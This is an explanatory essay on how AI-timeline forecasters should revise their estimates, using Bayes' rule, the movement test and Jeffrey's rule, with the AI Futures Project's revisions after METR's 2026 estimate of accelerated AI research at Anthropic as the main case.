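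The two would also need to say how far each indicator would move their forecasts. Suppose Lee gives the milestone an 8% chance of arriving within twenty years. He might think there is a 45% chance that 500,000 robots will ship in 2028 if the milestone will arrive in that twenty-year period, and a 15% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so reaching 500,000 should raise his forecast to 21%, and missing it should lower it to 5%. (All these probabilities are invented.) Writing down both numbers beforehand makes it harder to explain away a result later.

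The indicators also overlap. Building more robots usually makes each one cheaper, and cheaper robots sell in larger numbers, so the indicators in the first and third rows are likely to come true together. If both did, Lee shouldn't multiply his odds by the full ratio for each. He could instead give one forecast for a world where robots are common but still expensive to maintain, and another for a world where they are common and cheap to maintain.

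## How forecasters have revised their estimates, and how to test a revision

Few forecasters say in advance how far an indicator would move them, so other people usually have to judge a revision afterwards. In November 2026, a report on Anthropic's research led the AI Futures Project to move its dates for AI that can replace human researchers earlier by about a year or more. During 2025 the same group had moved its dates later. Someone who follows Bayes' rule will sometimes reverse too, so a reversal alone doesn't show that a forecaster is guessing. Research on forecasting shows what good revisions tend to look like, and probability theory limits how much a sound forecaster's numbers should move.

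### Small steps and timid steps

In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analysed a four-year tournament in which people made more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less skilled ones tended to repeat their first number or to make rare, large changes. The small steps were partly a result of skill, because the forecasters who took them had started from better estimates and had less to correct. A forecaster who starts far from the truth therefore can't expect the same accuracy just by making small updates.

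Small revisions can still add up. A forecaster who gets one independent piece of evidence a month, each with an illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.2, moves from 10% to 50% in a year. But evidence about AI tends to arrive more at once than news about an election, since a company may show outsiders its internal data once a year or never, so one big revision is not a sign of a poor forecaster.

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people usually revise their estimates too little when they see new evidence. In his best-known example, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The right answer is 97%, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and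 each blue chip divides them by 7/3, which leaves odds of about 30 to 1. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to revise their estimates as much as they should have after one.

Later experiments by Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people underreacted to strong evidence and overreacted to weak evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will give too much weight to a viral video and too little to a careful measurement.

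### Predictable updating

A sound forecaster can sometimes predict which way their next update will go, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in an essay on what he calls predictable updating. People often conclude otherwise because a forecaster's possible future probabilities have to average out to the present one. But someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of moving up to 100%. The 1% chance of dropping to zero balances the likely small rise, so the average is still 99%.

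You can think an event is unlikely and still expect that your estimate of its probability will probably rise. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign a mile ahead that says so. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate from 8% to 10%.

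Bayes' rule limits how likely a forecaster can expect a large rise to be. The chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold can be at most 1/x. If a forecaster at 10% saw a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, those cases alone would contribute 12% to their average future estimate, which should equal their current 10%.

Carlsmith noticed a related mistake in his own forecast. He had published a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more worried than 8% implied, so he concluded that the 5% had been too low.

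The same check works for the self-supporting agent. Suppose a forecaster gives this milestone a 5% chance, but also thinks there is an even chance that some agent will make a profit for three months in 2027, and would raise the forecast to 20% if one did. The present forecast should be at least 10%, half of 20%, and the forecaster can correct it without waiting for 2027.

### The movement test

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure two things:

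movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all the revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so a forecast that starts at 30% and runs until then should have an average movement of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

A forecast that swings six times between 30% and 50% has a movement of 6 × 0.2², or 0.24. That already exceeds its original uncertainty of 0.21, all of which remains because the forecast is back at 30%. If a forecaster's estimates often move like this, the forecaster is probably reacting to noise. Too little movement is also a bad sign. A forecast that climbs from 30% to 100% in seven equal steps has a movement of only 0.07. If that happened regularly, each step would predict the next, and the forecaster should have moved faster.

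One series proves little because movement varies a lot even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose such a forecaster stays at 30% until the outcome is known. The movement is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by 30% and 70%, is 0.21, but neither value is close to it.

The six swings are more suspicious, but they can happen too. By the 1/x limit, a forecast at 30% has at most a 60% chance of reaching 50%. For it to fall back to 30%, the chance that the event doesn't happen has to rise from 50% to 70%, and the same limit gives that at most a 71% chance. Three round trips therefore have at most an 8% chance. A sound forecaster with dozens of open questions could easily have one that looks like this, and critics would notice that one.

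The test also requires a probability for one fixed event. Forecasters of AI more often publish a median date, and they sometimes change the milestone when they revise the date.

### Kokotajlo's medians and the lengthening of 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have put dates on AI milestones for years, so their revisions are unusually easy to follow. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's history:

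| Forecast made | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines match human intelligence |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Human-level AI |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI |

The project now uses AGI to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earlier rows are less comparable because the project worked out the first two medians afterwards, from Kokotajlo's probabilities of 30% and 40% by 2040, and the third is for a different event. Still, his median clearly fell, by about four decades between 2018 and 2022, and then rose by more than three years during 2025.

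Some slippage is normal, because if a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, the median moves a month later with every month of waiting. That could explain at most one year of Kokotajlo's change, and the rest came from evidence. In February 2025 he cited an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and thought that slower gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had probably shaped his intuitions. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with him in August.

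A forecaster who had given such a jump a good chance was right to lower the forecast when it didn't come. Lifland's median also moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. He attributed the first two years of that change to corrections in the group's model and to evidence that AI could slow programmers down. That evidence was probably METR's first trial, which was too small and too specific to the tools of the time to justify moving a date a decade away by much.

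Newspapers made the lengthening of the forecast look bigger than it was. When AI Futures Project published its new model, it objected that The Guardian and others had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a median in the new one. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Several articles also mistook results based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view.

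### Graded predictions and the shorter dates of 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the predictions for 2025 in the group's AI 2027 scenario. They reported progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an average over very different results. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure from about 65% to 75%.

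Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace gives new dates. AI 2027, published in April 2025, put the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing and staff. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 90%, the takeoff would start in March 2027, without any adjustment for slower growth. The grading therefore supported a later date than the scenario's, but the delay it implied shrank within months as more data came in.

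Meanwhile, in April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the group's own median forecasts for an Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new measurements. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which saves about six months at his new rate.

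Opus 4.6 therefore shortened the forecast twice, once through its measured horizon and once through the requirement. If the model was more useful than its horizon suggested, that usefulness is separate evidence. But if Kokotajlo was impressed mainly because it could do long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

The change in August was small. The table lists the three milestones in Kokotajlo's 2026 forecasts separately. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without AI.

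| Forecast made | Automated Coder | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | December 2030 |
| April | Mid-2028 | – | About 1.5 years sooner |
| August | November 2027 | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November | – | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 (range across the group) |

Between August and November, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the SAR, the harder milestone, about a year earlier. Comparing his August date for the Automated Coder with his November date for the SAR hides this change, because both dates are in 2027. The other forecasters had further to move, since Lifland's August median was January 2030 even for the Automated Coder.

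### METR's estimate and the November revision

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data, and estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

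Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The figure can be approximated by treating AI's share as 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale, which gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

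They responded in two ways. One was to extrapolate several trends without the full model. The other was to keep the old model but discard every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate:

| Method | Arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
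| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating through better software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Filtering the runs applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for each run that matches the evidence and 0 for every other run. If the model had produced 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have had a speedup of at least 1.7. The remaining runs are unusual because AI became good at research very early in them. In the median remaining run, AI's research judgement already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026, so a SAR followed within months.

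When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. In most of the runs that matched November's figure, the speedup had risen even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. This suggests that the February date depends heavily on which facts the runs have to match. Filtering also can't add a cause that the model lacks. If Anthropic's progress sped up partly because training methods changed, a model without such a change will match the whole speedup by overstating AI's ability.

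The extrapolations don't have this problem, but they aren't independent. They use much of the same data from one company, and two of them rely on what its staff say about their own speed. Their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is therefore weaker evidence for those dates than agreement among five independent measurements would be.

### Whether the model or the measurement was wrong

When a measurement shows something that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the measurement or the model could be wrong. An invented example shows how to weigh the two possibilities. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the model is sound. A large speedup caused by AI has a 4% chance if the model is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the speedup is large, METR would report a doubling 60% of the time. It would also report one 5% of the time when the speedup isn't large, perhaps because something else raised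 Anthropic's scores.

After METR's report, the chance of a large speedup rises from 9% to 55%, and the chance that the model is unsound rises from 20% to 43%. There is still a 45% chance that the measurement is misleading. If the forecaster had trusted the model completely, the chance of a large speedup would have risen to only 33%. So most of a big revision can come from allowing beforehand that the model might be wrong.

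METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the change, the AI-caused speedup could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end would fall within his expected range and leave almost nothing to explain.

Critics have focused on what caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the best scores on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Companies train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore roughly doubled once,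 and Anthropic's speedup may simply be the same one OpenAI had earlier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides a precedent for such a change. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two separate straight lines fitted those measures best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison with other developers supports the same reading, because its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone's models. METR said the gap could also have other explanations, as Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

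Another possibility is that a larger model caused a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well, though a jump alone doesn't. If so, growth did accelerate, but by less than a steeper line drawn through the jump suggests, and a forecaster who extends that line would project a one-time gain into the future.

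METR had evidence that could bear on all of this, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. That is the point on which nostalgebraist disagrees.

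The conclusion could be true even though some of the evidence is redacted. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the conclusion. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider should trust the measured speedup more than the 80% attributed to AI.

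### Jeffrey's rule

Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes that the forecaster has learned something for certain. METR did publish an estimate of about two, which is certain, but whether the estimate is right is not. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dealt with such cases in the 1960s. One of his examples was a person looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight, who thinks it is green but admits that it might be blue. His rule takes the forecast that would be right in each case and weights it by the chance of that case:

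new probability = P(claim if the evidence is right) × trust + P(claim if it is wrong) × (1 − trust)

Suppose a forecaster thinks METR's estimate is 70% likely to be right, and would give a SAR by the end of 2027 an 80% chance if it is right and a 20% chance if it isn't. The new forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, compared with 80% if the forecaster treated the estimate as certain. With these illustrative numbers, each ten-point increase in confidence in the estimate raises the forecast by six points.

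The trust a forecaster places in an estimate should already reflect how surprising the estimate was. In the example with the unsound model, the chance that the speedup was really large came out at 55%, and using that as the trust gives 53%. A forecaster who sets the trust at 70% because METR's methods look 70% reliable has left out the result's low prior probability.

The rule can also use more than two cases. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that the true speedup is 1.3, 50% that it is 2 and 20% that it is 3, and would put the probability of a SAR by the end of 2027 at 25%, 55% and 80% in those cases. The forecast is then the weighted average, 51%. This is a less drastic way to use METR's report than keeping only the model runs that match a single figure.

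Jeffrey's rule can also carry the revision over to other milestones. Suppose the self-supporting agent has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if a SAR arrives by the end of 2027, and a 12% chance otherwise. Raising the chance of a SAR from 20% to 62% then raises the forecast for the agent from 15% to 20%. The agent forecast changes much less because AI that speeds up research would still have to find customers and keep its accounts open to support itself. A forecaster who already assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months should raise that forecast even less, since that rate includes some of the same acceleration.

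### The charge of overreaction

Other forecasters revised their estimates by very different amounts after METR's report. Mowshowitz made only a minor revision and argued that a major one, though probably wise, meant that the forecaster had made a mistake earlier. That isn't always true, because events with a 4% chance do happen to people who reason well. But he has a point in this case. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup, and AI company staff had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their work. Forecasters who discounted this evidence until METR confirmed it may have been updating too little, as Edwards's subjects did in his experiments with bags of poker chips.

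Cotra reacted more strongly and called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She reasoned that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If computing power and labour matter equally to research, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since new ideas get harder to find, she put the necessary speedup today at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report.

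Her result is very sensitive to the starting estimate because she squares it. If AI made algorithms improve only 1.5 times as fast, squaring would give a labour speedup of 2.25. The staff reports partly support the higher figure, though people who use AI at work have previously overestimated how much it helps them.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately toward progress then continuing to accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR's estimate made Davidson much more confident that better AI will supply more research labour. It is much weaker evidence that this labour will add to total research effort, because a shortage of computing for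 experiments could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

Davidson's breakdown also implies that if AI didn't cause the faster progress, and neither hiring nor computing for experiments sped up a lot, progress must have been easier to make than people thought. Someone who accepts the measurement but rejects METR's explanation should therefore still expect somewhat faster progress than before. Davidson ended up less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be.

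We can't tell from the movement test whether the project overreacted. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of TED-AI before 2028 was 55% in January 2025, 20% a year later and 50% in November 2026. (The first two figures are invented, and the third is the middle of the group's range.) The movement so far is 0.21, a little below his initial uncertainty of 0.25, but almost all of that uncertainty remains. By the 1/x limit, a sound forecaster's estimate would fall that far and climb back at most 22% of the time, so the reversal is only mildly suspicious.

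Future measurements will be a better test. If Anthropic's speedup is a late version of OpenAI's, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate. If AI is causing the speedup and the effect compounds, they should rise faster, and other companies with equally capable agents should speed up too. The filtered model can be checked sooner, since it gives a 50% chance of a SAR by February 2027. A forecaster might consider it and a slower account, which gives only a 5% chance by then, equally likely. If no SAR has arrived by the end of that month, the forecaster's probability that the filtered model is right should fall from 50% to 34%. But outsiders may have trouble applying this test, because a SAR depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and the company may not tell them.
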